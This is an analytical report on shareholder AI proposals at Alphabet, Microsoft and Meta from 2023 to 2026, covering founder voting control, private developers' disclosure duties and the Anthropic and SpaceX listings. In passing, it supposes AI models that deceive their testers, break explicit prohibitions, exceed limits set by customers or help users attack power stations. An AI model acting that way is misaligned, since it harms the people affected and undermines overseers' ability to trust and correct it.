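Between June 2023 and June 2026, shareholders of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta voted on at least 26 requests about artificial intelligence, and all of them failed. The most popular, a 2024 request that Microsoft report on where it gets its training data, won 36% of the vote. Shareholders do not appear to have used any of the 26 to ask for safety test results or a list of incidents involving the company's models.

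### The votes since 2023

Listed companies report the votes for, votes against and abstentions at their annual meetings on Form 8-K, as in Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2023). In the table, total support means votes for as a share of votes for and against. The independent vote leaves out the shares of founders and other insiders. It is an estimate for Meta and Alphabet because neither publishes its results by share class. Microsoft's results need no such estimate because every share has one vote.

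| Meeting | Request | Lead filer, where named | Total support | Independent vote, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, June 2023 | Disclose more about its algorithms | Trillium | 17.0% | – |
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | Arjuna Capital | 21.2% | – |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | Arjuna Capital | 16.7% | 54–56% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Assess how AI-targeted advertising affects human rights | – | 14.5% | 46% |
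| Alphabet, June 2024 | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | Trillium | 7.4% | – |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | Arjuna Capital | 17.6% | 46% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Assess how AI-targeted advertising affects human rights | – | 19% | – |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on sources of AI training data | National Legal and Policy Center | 36.2% | – |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | – | 18.7% | – |
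| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | – | 9.7% | – |
| Meta, May 2025 | Report on use of data in AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 9.9% | 32% |
| Meta, May 2025 | Report on deepfakes in child exploitation | – | 6.5% | 21% |
| Alphabet, June 2025 | Report on use of data in AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.4% | – |
| Alphabet, June 2025 | Assess how AI-targeted advertising affects human rights | Shareholder Association for Research & Education (SHARE) | 14.3% | – |
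| Alphabet, June 2025 | Report on religious and political bias in AI | Inspire Investing | 0.5% | – |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Assess its human rights checks on customers' use of AI and cloud services | About 60 investors | 26.3% | – |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on use of data in AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 13.4% | – |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | – | 8.8% | – |
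| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on censorship by AI | – | 0.7% | – |
| Meta, May 2026 | Report on use of data in AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 10.2% | 33% |
| Meta, May 2026 | Assess data protection in AI chatbots | – | 6.6% | 21% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on use of data in AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.3% | 38% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Assess further steps against AI misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | 9.3% | 29% |
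| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on gaps in control of customers' data, including governments' use of its cloud and AI | Zevin Asset Management | 6.0% | 19% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | SHARE | 3.7% | 12% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on water use in AI development | Inspire Investing | 1.5% | 5% |
| Microsoft, 8 December 2026 | Assess its human rights checks on customers' use of AI and cloud services | Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary | Vote due | – |

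The table leaves out a proposal about preloading AI apps on Android phones, raised from the floor of Alphabet's 2025 meeting. According to Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2025), it received 342 votes in favor and 12.5 billion against. A shareholder who can't afford a campaign could expect roughly the same result if the SEC repeals Rule 14a-8 and requests no longer appear on the company's proxy card.

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. The number of proposals, which includes requests about emissions from data centres, rose into double digits. Part of the fall in support comes from this longer ballot and the more unusual requests on it. Some of the newer requests had almost no support, such as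 one for a workers' AI council at Amazon, which got 0.001%.

Results for repeated requests are mixed. Support for the data request held steady at Meta and Alphabet. The misinformation request at Alphabet got about half as much support in 2026 as in 2024, although the later version asked for an outside assessment instead of a company report. The sharpest drop was at Microsoft, where support for the data request fell from 36.2% (Microsoft, *Form 8-K*, 2024) to 13.4% a year later (Microsoft, 2025). The difference is about 1.1 billion votes, or 15% of all Microsoft shares. Only large institutions hold that many, so some of them must have changed how they voted.

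### What shareholders asked for

| Subject | Number of requests | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and users' data | 7 | 36.2%, Microsoft 2024 |
| Misinformation and deepfakes | 6 | 21.2%, Microsoft 2023 |
| Human rights, including surveillance and targeted advertising | 6 | 26.3%, Microsoft 2025 |
| Environment | 3 | 9.7%, Microsoft 2024 |
| Board oversight | 2 | 7.4%, Alphabet 2024 |
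| Political or religious bias and censorship | 2 | 0.7%, Microsoft 2025 |
| Algorithms in general | 1 | 17.0%, Alphabet 2023 |

No category covers models that deceive their testers, ignore instructions or help people make weapons. The retired teacher wants to know how often Larkfield's agents break explicit prohibitions, and these companies' shareholders do not seem to have voted on a request like that before.

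The misinformation requests come fairly close, in one respect, to asking for known safety problems. PRI's *Report on Generative AI Misinformation/Disinformation Risks*, an entry in an investor network's database, gives the text of the 2024 request to Alphabet. The filers wanted a yearly report on the risks to the company and to "public welfare", the steps Alphabet planned to take, and how it would measure whether those steps worked. An honest answer to the last part would have to indicate roughly how much false material still gets past the safeguards. That would be a known safety problem, though a milder one than a model that breaks into computers.

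But the same text allowed Alphabet to omit "proprietary or legally privileged information". Such wording is common in shareholder proposals and helps them look reasonable. A company could use it to leave out internal test results and much of what its lawyers had written about them. If Alphabet had received a similar request about privacy in 2018, it could probably have written a detailed, favorable report without mentioning the Google+ memo.

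The National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative group that later made a deal with Microsoft over proposal rights, structures its data proposals in nearly the same way. Its 2025 request to Alphabet, recorded in PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight*, asked about "unethical or improper usage of external data" in building AI. As evidence, the group cited an Irish inquiry into one of Alphabet's AI models and a settlement over tracking people who browsed in private mode. At Microsoft, National Legal and Policy Center (2025) pointed to Recall, a feature that takes screenshots of users' activity. All of this had already been in the news. Outsiders can ask a company to explain a problem that journalists or regulators have found, but they cannot name one known only to the company's testers.

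The human rights requests concern what happens after a sale. Zevin's request at Alphabet was about government customers, and cited the company's cloud contract with Israel. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of Zevin's directors wanted to know whether Google can see how a government uses its tools and would step in if it found misuse. These are good questions about safeguards, and a full answer might describe real incidents. But they are about customers who misuse a working product, and have little to do with models that misbehave on their own.

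### Removing the founders' votes

Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13.5% of Meta's stock in 2024 but had around 61% of the votes, according to ESG Investor's *AI Proposals Ask Tech Giants to go "Beyond Platitudes"*. His Class B shares carry ten votes each, compared with one for the Class A shares that the public buys.

The misinformation request of that year shows how much this matters. In Meta's *Form 8-K* (2024), the company reported 838.8 million votes for it and 4,175.4 million against, or 16.7% support. Class B accounted for 3,448.1 million of the votes present at the meeting. (Meta calls these "shares", but its totals add up only if they are votes.) Now assume that the Class B holders all voted, and all voted against. Without them, 727.3 million opposing votes remain:

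838.8 ÷ (838.8 + 727.3) = 53.6%

On that assumption, 53.6% of the other votes cast supported the request. Open MIC, a media and technology campaign group that was one of the filers, published the same figure in *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*. It later gave 56.3% in *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024). Reaching 56.3% requires excluding about 76 million more opposing votes. These might come from ordinary shares held by other insiders, but Open MIC does not show its calculation, so 53.6% is the safer number.

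The request's majority among outside votes is thin. If the owners of just 2% of the Class B votes supported the request, then fewer than half of the outside votes did. Even that much Class B support seems unlikely, because Zuckerberg holds nearly all of Class B. In *Meta AGM Results*, the newsletter writer corpgov subtracted about 3,419 million votes for Zuckerberg from the 2026 results, and Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) implies that Class B had 3,423 million votes at that meeting.

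Meta's shareholders have also asked the company to publish vote results by share class, which would make these estimates unnecessary. That proposal failed too, with 20% of all votes and, by corpgov's estimate, 65% of the votes not cast by Zuckerberg.

At Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control 52.7% of the votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates the independent vote in the same way, by subtracting all 8,358 million Class B votes from the opposition. By this estimate, support for the data request rises from 12% to 38%. Even if every outside vote had been in favour, the request would have received only 32% of the total vote.

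Founder control also makes it harder to bring a request back. At Alphabet's 2026 turnout, reaching the 15% needed on a second vote took 47% of the outside votes, and reaching the 25% needed on a third took 78%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that the data request can return in 2027, but it seems to apply the 15% threshold only after a third vote. Shareholders had already voted on the request twice, so its 12% was not enough. The request also fell short on its second vote at Meta and Microsoft, so all three companies could now refuse to print it again.

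The shares Alphabet gives its staff as pay are a third class, Class C, which has no votes. Google's testers may know more than anyone else about what is wrong with its models, but these shares do not let them vote on a safety report or propose one.

In 2023, a request for a misinformation report at Microsoft won 21% of the votes cast. A request at Meta won 17% the next year, but that represented far more agreement among outside investors. This does not prove that those investors considered Meta's AI more dangerous, since some may have been protesting about Zuckerberg's control. On the same assumptions, if every Meta share had carried one vote, the request would have won about 44% and still failed, because the Class B holders would have cast about 345 million votes against it.

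### Why the boards objected

All three boards have mostly argued that their companies already do what shareholders request. Meta answered the 2024 misinformation request by pointing to its "five pillars of Responsible AI" and called the report unnecessary. *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Alphabet cited its risk frameworks, its testing before launch and its "public reporting". GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business* reports that Microsoft opposed six requests later that year, citing existing programs and safeguards each time.

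The filers replied that listing safeguards does not show whether they work. Julia Cedarholm of Arjuna Capital told ESG Investor that her firm wanted "quantitative metrics" and had so far seen only "platitudes". Open MIC complained in *Shareholders Prepare to Vote on Handling of Generative AI* (2024) that neither Meta nor Alphabet reported on how well it kept its promises about AI.

The filers have the stronger argument. Alphabet's claim about public reporting had some substance, because Google publishes safety test results in its model cards, but the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late. Google can also change its principles. In 2024, the investment firm Trillium asked Alphabet to make a board committee responsible for carrying out its AI Principles, and the proposal got 7.4% of the vote. The next year, Google rewrote the principles and dropped its pledge to avoid certain weapons and surveillance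 technologies. In 2026, the board still cited the AI Principles as a reason to reject a request for a report on misinformation.

Requests about board oversight have done worse than requests for reports. Glass Lewis thinks investors hesitate to overrule a board unless the filer identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Directors may also resist such proposals to avoid personal blame. The law firm Wachtell Lipton warned that the proposals would make particular directors "publicly and individually accountable" for failures. That accountability is a good reason for anyone who wants a board to ask about test results to support the proposals.

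### Index funds and proxy advisers

Apart from the founders, the biggest voters are usually the firms that run index funds, such as Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street. An index fund holds shares in every company on a list, so its manager cannot sell Alphabet's shares even if it objects to the company's safety record. The manager can only talk to the company or vote.

Index funds are as diversified as investors can be, so they have a good financial reason to want safety reports, but their managers seldom vote for proposals requesting them. Vanguard supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals it considered at US companies in the 2024 season, and BlackRock supported about 4% of those it voted on worldwide. If the big index managers cast a quarter of the votes at Microsoft in 2025 and all opposed the human rights request, the 26% of votes in favor would be 35% of the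 votes cast by other shareholders.

Public funds have been more willing to support these requests. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the New York City Comptroller's office and CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, all backed Microsoft's 2023 misinformation request, according to Open MIC. But large investors can have few votes at any one company. The coalition behind Zevin's request at Alphabet managed $1.15 trillion but held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, or 0.05% of the company. Norway's fund announced before the meeting that it would support the request, which still got only 6% of the total vote and an estimated 19% of the independent vote.

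Few investors have time to study hundreds of ballots, so many pay a proxy adviser for recommendations. The two main advisers are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. ISS recommended voting for the 2024 misinformation request at Meta. In 2025 it also backed the request about Microsoft's human rights checks, which Glass Lewis opposed. GeekWire calls ISS's endorsement rare for a first-time filing. Both requests won more support than most others in the table. That may show ISS's influence, or ISS may have picked requests that investors already found persuasive.

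Investors have also supported AI requests more strongly at some other companies. A request for a report on the company's use of AI received 43% of the vote at Netflix in 2024, 24% at Warner Bros. Discovery and 2% at Paramount, which has unequal voting shares, according to The Conference Board's *Proxy Voting Weekly Digest* (2024). A similar request received 37.5% at Apple. These results suggest that many institutional investors will vote for some form of additional disclosure about AI.

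Political pressure now works against shareholder campaigns. In February 2025, SEC staff warned that fund managers with large stakes could face heavier reporting duties if they pressed companies to change, for instance by threatening to vote against directors. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14366, aimed mainly at proxy advisers. It told the SEC to reconsider its rules on proxy advisers and shareholder proposals, asked the Federal Trade Commission to look into possible breaches of competition law, and told the Labor Department to review the advisers' role in pension plans.

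The order probably makes it riskier for an adviser to recommend a request that looks political, and critics could easily call AI safety political. But the order cannot explain most of the decline in support. By Glass Lewis's figures, average support had already dropped from 21.4% to 9.8% before Trump signed it, and fell only another 2.2 points afterwards. Glass Lewis had also announced in October 2025 that it would stop issuing a single set of house recommendations from 2027.

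### What the companies changed

The best-documented case is Microsoft's. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft investigated, found evidence supporting the report and cut off some of the unit's services in September. The shareholder request about its human rights checks was then on the ballot for 5 December.

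On 5 November, Microsoft told its employees that they could now use an internal portal, anonymously if they wished, to report technology they believed was being developed or used against company policy. It also said it was strengthening the human rights review it conducts before signing sensitive contracts. Because the message concerned a matter on the ballot, the company filed it with the SEC as *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025).

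The message describes the changes as lessons from the investigation, so the *Guardian* deserves most of the credit for them. The shareholder request had a smaller effect, but one that is easier to establish. It made an internal message public a month before the vote. The portal could also matter for AI safety, since it covers how Microsoft develops technology as well as who buys it. An engineer who thought Microsoft had released a model in breach of its testing policy could presumably report it there. But the message doesn't commit Microsoft to publishing what employees report.

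Microsoft released a summary of its investigation in June 2026. In Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the filers, who are campaigning for votes, complain that the summary lacks a methodology, specific findings and deadlines. They also accuse Microsoft of retaliating by firing four workers who had protested, and argue that this may discourage others from reporting problems. The request returns on 8 December with 56 filers, who hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, almost four times as much as last year's group held.

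JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, opposed the 2025 request, which it considers part of a campaign to boycott Israel. ADL (2025) welcomed the request's rejection by more than 70% of the votes. Because people on both sides were also voting about Gaza, the 26% support is a poor measure of how many investors worry about AI safeguards.

At Alphabet, the evidence for an effect is weaker. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits one request with moving the company, the one to give the audit committee formal responsibility for AI. Alphabet had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, and its board cited the new committee when it opposed the request. But the filers must have written the request after that committee existed, because in its text, in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment*, they object to changes made to the committees'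 charters in October 2025. A likelier cause is a derivative suit over Alphabet's antitrust troubles, which the company settled earlier in 2025 by agreeing, among other things, to set up a board committee on risk and compliance.

The filers also say the October changes removed oversight of civil and human rights from both charters. If so, the clearest change to the board's duties in this period went against what they wanted.

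Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report in May 2024, five months after 21% of votes were cast for the misinformation request. The vote may not have prompted the report, because Microsoft had already promised the White House in July 2023 that it would report on its AI work every year.

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta do not appear to have publicly agreed to disclose safety information in return for the withdrawal of an AI request, though they may have made private deals. Filers withdrew three of the twelve requests that Amazon tried to exclude in 2025, and Glass Lewis does not explain what they got in return. Concessions can be small. In 2018, Trillium withdrew a request about board diversity after Alphabet put Sundar Pichai on the board's Executive Committee, which did not meet in 2025.

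A proposal that won its vote achieved more. GeekWire's *Nirvana's Krist Novoselic and other Microsoft shareholders press company on AI safety* reports that Arjuna Capital once backed a successful proposal at Microsoft about sexual harassment, and that the company then commissioned and published a report on its policies. The vote was advisory, but the board evidently felt pressure to act on it.

### Research on requests that lose

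Most research on the question concerns environmental and social proposals, which, like the AI requests, rarely win. In *Shareholder Activism on Sustainability Issues* (2016), Grewal, Serafeim and Yoon examined 2,665 proposals and found that companies tended to improve on the issue a proposal had raised, even though almost none of the proposals won a majority. In *Shareholder Activism and Firms' Voluntary Disclosure of Climate Change Risks* (2021), Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan found that companies facing environmental proposals went on to disclose more about climate risk, particularly when the pressure came from institutional investors.

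By contrast, an older paper, *Investor Activism, Managerial Responsiveness, and Corporate Social Performance* (David, Bloom and Hillman, 2007), found that companies' social performance tended to get worse after they received shareholder proposals. The paper suggests that managers resist activists with money and effort they could have spent on the problem.

All such studies are hard to interpret because activists choose their targets. If activists favour companies already under pressure from regulators or the press, those companies might have changed anyway, as Microsoft probably would have after the *Guardian*'s report. Climate disclosure is also easier to win. By the 2010s, companies had standard questionnaires to fill in, and many already calculated their emissions. No comparable standard exists for reporting how often a model deceives its testers.

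Shareholder requests that are voted down therefore probably lead AI developers to publish somewhat more about their policies and processes. The research gives much less reason to expect developers to reveal a specific flaw they would rather keep quiet.

### Requests for 2027

The first AI requests for the 2027 meetings are mainly about money. On 30 November 2026, SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, announced proposals asking Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to report how much revenue their AI products bring in and how much those products would need to bring in to earn a competitive return. None of the four has disclosed this, according to the group's *Artificial Intelligence*.

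On the same page, SOC Investment Group also notes that even the leading developers acknowledge "significant, and perhaps existential, risks to society". Alphabet alone spent $91.4 billion on capital investment in 2025, 74% more than the year before, and AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. A request about returns may therefore attract large fund managers who would never vote for one about misinformation. Their chance to vote on it depends partly on whether the SEC repeals Rule 14a-8 before the companies send out their proxy statements in the spring.

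## Private developers and what changes when they go public

Nobody could have put any of those requests to OpenAI, because Rule 14a-8 applies only to companies that have registered a class of shares under the 1934 Act. Registration also usually creates the duty to file annual reports. OpenAI has never had to register its shares, although it is worth more than almost any company that has.

### Raising billions in private

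A company must register any sale of shares with the SEC unless an exemption applies. Large start-ups mostly use the exemption for private offerings. Under Rule 506(b), a company can raise any amount from any number of accredited investors, and from up to 35 other people if they know enough to judge the investment, as long as it does not advertise the offering. It then sends the SEC a short notice, Form D, which lists its executives and directors and the amount it is raising but has no section on risks.

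The Supreme Court explained in SEC v. Ralston Purina (1953) that private offerings are for buyers who can "fend for themselves", which means they can get the information they need without the SEC's help. A fund considering a $1 billion investment in OpenAI can ask for test results and decline to invest if it doesn't get them. But it will normally sign a confidentiality agreement first, so what it learns stays private.

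Employees may also see more than the public does. A private company that pays staff in shares under another exemption, Rule 701, must give them financial statements and a description of the risks once it issues more than $10 million in shares in a year. Thousands of people could receive this information and all be barred from publishing it.

A company must also report if it has too many shareholders, usually 2,000, not counting people paid in shares. Congress raised the limit from 500 in 2012, after the lower limit had pushed Google and Facebook towards their listings. A fund that pools money from 300 people to buy OpenAI shares normally counts as one shareholder, unless its organisers set it up mainly to get round the limit. A company worth more than $1 trillion can therefore stay private for as long as investors keep funding it.

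### OpenAI's unpublished prospectus

A company that decides to list can keep its disclosures secret for months. It submits a draft prospectus to SEC staff, who comment on it in private. It doesn't have to publish the document until 15 days before its executives start the roadshow, the meetings where they pitch the shares to investors. Congress created this confidential review in 2012 for companies with modest revenues, and the SEC later opened it to all companies.

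Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC. MLex's *Anthropic submits confidential S-1 to SEC in advance of IPO* (2026) noted that the company's account of its risks would remain confidential for now. Anthropic (2026) filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October, 147 days after the announcement and 24 days before its shares began trading. Anyone who relied on the prospectus would have learned about the July break-ins nearly three months after Anthropic disclosed them on its website.

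OpenAI also submitted a draft in June. In an interview on 11 September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had lowered its targets for both the amount and the valuation because investors were less interested than it had hoped.

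Altman's reason for delaying the listing is respectable. A private company can delay a dangerous model without an immediate fall in its share price. But delaying the listing also postpones the registration statement, in which OpenAI would have to describe that danger to the public and accept liability for getting it wrong. SEC staff have had a draft since June, which the public might never see if OpenAI abandoned the listing.

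### Fraud rules in private share sales

Rule 10b-5 covers every sale of securities, including OpenAI's current fundraising. If the company told investors that its agents stay within the limits customers set, but left out tests showing that they don't, those investors could sue.

Investors in a private developer would find it harder to prove reliance than Larkfield's shareholders would. Courts presume that investors relied on a company's public statements only if its shares trade in an efficient market, and private shares don't. Each investor would have to prove that it relied on the particular statement, and its purchase contract may say that it relied on nothing outside the contract. The rule therefore gives OpenAI a reason to tell investors, such as a sovereign wealth fund, about a dangerous model, but little reason to tell anyone else.

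The rule also applies to employees who sell their shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to outside investors. A tester who sold while knowing of a serious flaw unknown to the buyers could be liable for insider trading. She could avoid liability by keeping her shares, which would protect the buyers' money without revealing the flaw.

### The SEC's inquiry into OpenAI

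The SEC can also investigate private companies. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and he returned four days later. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the SEC was investigating whether OpenAI had misled its investors. The agency had subpoenaed the company in December and was examining Altman's internal communications. The board's accusation was relevant to the investigation because a chief executive who had misled his directors might also have misled investors.

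The SEC does not appear to have announced any charges or said whether the inquiry is over. The inquiry may also have had little to do with safety. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. Still, the SEC can subpoena messages that no journalist could demand, and it was able to subpoena OpenAI years before any listing.

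SEC Rule 21F-17 bars companies from impeding anyone who wants to report a possible securities violation to the agency, for instance by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI over restrictive agreements with its staff. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms. The rule would help an engineer who believed OpenAI had lied to investors about a model, but it would be much less useful to one who only thought the model was dangerous. It also doesn't give anyone a right to publish the evidence.

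### What Microsoft and Amazon disclose about their partners

Accounting rules require a private developer's listed partners to disclose some of its finances. Microsoft reported that its investment in OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2025. Because Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, outsiders could estimate that OpenAI had lost around $11.5 billion that quarter. While Anthropic was still private, Amazon recorded a gain of billions of dollars on its Anthropic preferred stock in a quarterly report, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

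These figures are financial. Microsoft would have to disclose a safety problem at OpenAI only if a rule required it and the problem was material to Microsoft. Suppose OpenAI found a flaw that would reduce its value by 10% if it became public. If Microsoft still owns about a quarter of OpenAI, its stake would lose about $31 billion, or 1% of a company worth $3 trillion. That barely meets the generous yardstick applied to Larkfield, and few flaws would reduce OpenAI's value that much. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models in its own products, which could add to its losses. However, it can't disclose a test result that OpenAI hasn't shared with it.

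OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has to file a public tax return, which adds a little public information. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. But the committee could do so without the public learning why. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies non-profits, told Stokel-Walker it is hard to judge how well such companies are governed because "they’re not required to make very much public".

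### What listing added at Anthropic

Anthropic had the same freedom until this autumn. It now has to file regular reports like any other listed company. Its first annual report is due by 31 March 2027, and by then it will have to decide whether the risk factors in its prospectus, including those about its models' behaviour, are still accurate. Investors who buy on the exchange can also rely on the efficient-market presumption if they sue.

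Listing also made Anthropic explain who controls it. Before the prospectus came out, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, pieced the arrangements together from the company's charter. The agreement governing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, was not public, and the trust had no duty to file anything. Anthropic has since had to describe the trust's powers in a document its directors signed.

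The company has five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
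| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

After the IPO, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google held 13.4%, but neither has a general vote, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Their computing and financing contracts with Anthropic give them other rights, but Zinner cautions that having these rights is not evidence that they have used them to pressure the company.

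The founders' single share elects the other three directors, so the founders and the trust together choose the whole board. Issuing more stock to the public does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. Their share disappears if the company that holds it includes fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

### A shareholder proposal at Anthropic

Suppose an Anthropic shareholder requests a yearly report on how often its models break explicit prohibitions in tests. If the founders vote their special share against the request, it fails by 50.1% to 49.9%, even if every Class A share supports it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the warning in Anthropic's filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

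A more realistic level of support might be 38% of Class A, the estimated independent vote for the data request at Alphabet in 2026. If everyone voted, that would be 19% of all votes at Anthropic, compared with 12% at Alphabet. This would be enough on a second vote for the request to qualify for a third, but it would need 25% on the third to qualify for a fourth. To reach 25%, it would need half of all Class A votes, or 56% of those cast if a fifth of the Class A shares did not vote. The founders' own Class A shares, about 240 million each, would make this even harder.

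But the founders control the special share's votes only if a majority of them agree on how to cast them. Otherwise, those votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If three founders supported the safety report, three opposed it and one was undecided, a request with 60% of the Class A vote would win 60% of the total. Such a split could plausibly happen at a company whose founders say they set it up because they were worried about AI. It can't happen at Meta, where Zuckerberg alone holds the controlling votes.

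Even then, the vote would be advisory. Shareholders of an ordinary company can threaten to vote out directors who ignore a successful proposal, but Anthropic's outside shareholders cannot. The trustees of Anthropic's trust can remove four of the seven directors, and they are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. A proposal that lost overall but won most of the outside vote might therefore do more good by persuading the trustees than by embarrassing the board.

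It is uncertain how much the trustees would do. Under the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety, and reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. But a report on test results is a modest request, and trustees who care about good governance would have reason to want one.

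The vote would also be easier to interpret than Meta's. The founders' special share has a fixed weight, so outsiders who knew how the founders had voted it could subtract its votes exactly. They would then have to estimate only how the founders voted their Class A shares.

Most new shareholders will have to wait before they can file a proposal. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its IPO shares for individuals. Someone who bought about 300 shares at the offering price of $83 would meet Rule 14a-8's $25,000 threshold but could not file until November 2027, after owning the shares for a year. Someone who bought 25 shares, for just over $2,000, would have to wait until November 2029. The SEC may have repealed the rule by those dates. Early employees and investors who held voting shares before the listing might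 qualify sooner.

### SpaceX and Texas law

SpaceX shows how little going public can add to shareholders' power. The company is incorporated in Texas, according to the cover of its prospectus. Its Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, and Musk holds most of them. He had about 85% of all votes shortly before the IPO. At that level, a proposal he opposed could win every other vote and still get only about 15%, short of the 25% needed to resubmit it after a third attempt. Sen, Kerber and McGee reported for Reuters in May that SpaceX's policies would weaken the usual protections for shareholders "in unprecedented ways".

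Shareholders may be unable to bring a proposal to a vote. SpaceX uses a 2025 Texas law under which investors need $1 million in stock or 3% of the company to force one, according to To Vima's *SpaceX IPO is designed to keep Musk in absolute control*. They must also have held the stock for six months. The $1 million threshold is 500 times the minimum in Rule 14a-8.

The Texas law also requires the shareholder to solicit the holders of 67% of the voting power. Cape Fear Advisors' *The Three Layer Cake* seems mistaken in calling this mathematically impossible for anyone but the controlling shareholder, because soliciting votes means asking for them, whether or not the holders agree. Musk holds more than 67%, so on a literal reading, asking him alone might be enough. The main obstacle is likely to be the cost of preparing the solicitation materials and contesting any objection from SpaceX.

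It is unclear whether the Texas limits can override Rule 14a-8. SpaceX could argue that a smaller shareholder's proposal is improper under state law, which is one of the rule's grounds for exclusion. The shareholder would reply that a federal rule takes priority over state law. If the SEC repeals Rule 14a-8, the shareholder will lose that argument and the Texas limits will apply.

SpaceX was also the first major company to go public with mandatory arbitration under the SEC's 2025 policy, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), by the law professor Mohsen Manesh, explains that the company's bylaws send every shareholder dispute to the Texas Business Court first, and to arbitration only if that court cannot hear it. Federal law reserves Rule 10b-5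 claims for federal courts, so the Texas court can't hear them and they go to arbitration. Section 11 claims over the prospectus stay in the Texas court, contrary to some press reports that all shareholder disputes would go to arbitration. Shareholders may not bring a class action in either place.

If SpaceX's testers found that Grok would help users break into power stations, and the company then told investors that Grok's safeguards worked, an investor who bought shares because of that statement would have to take a claim to arbitration alone. That would be worth the cost only for a large investor. If the false statement had been in the prospectus, the investor could sue in a public court, but still alone.

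The bylaws do make the arbitration unusually like a trial, since the arbitrators must keep a transcript and give reasons for their decision, and a court can review the decision for legal errors. If shareholders bring more than three similar claims within three years, all but the first must wait until the first is decided, though that decision does not bind the others. Shareholders who want to sue the directors on the company's behalf need 3% of the stock, a stake Manesh values at about $37 billion. Few investors could afford that, so the requirement looks like a ban in practice.

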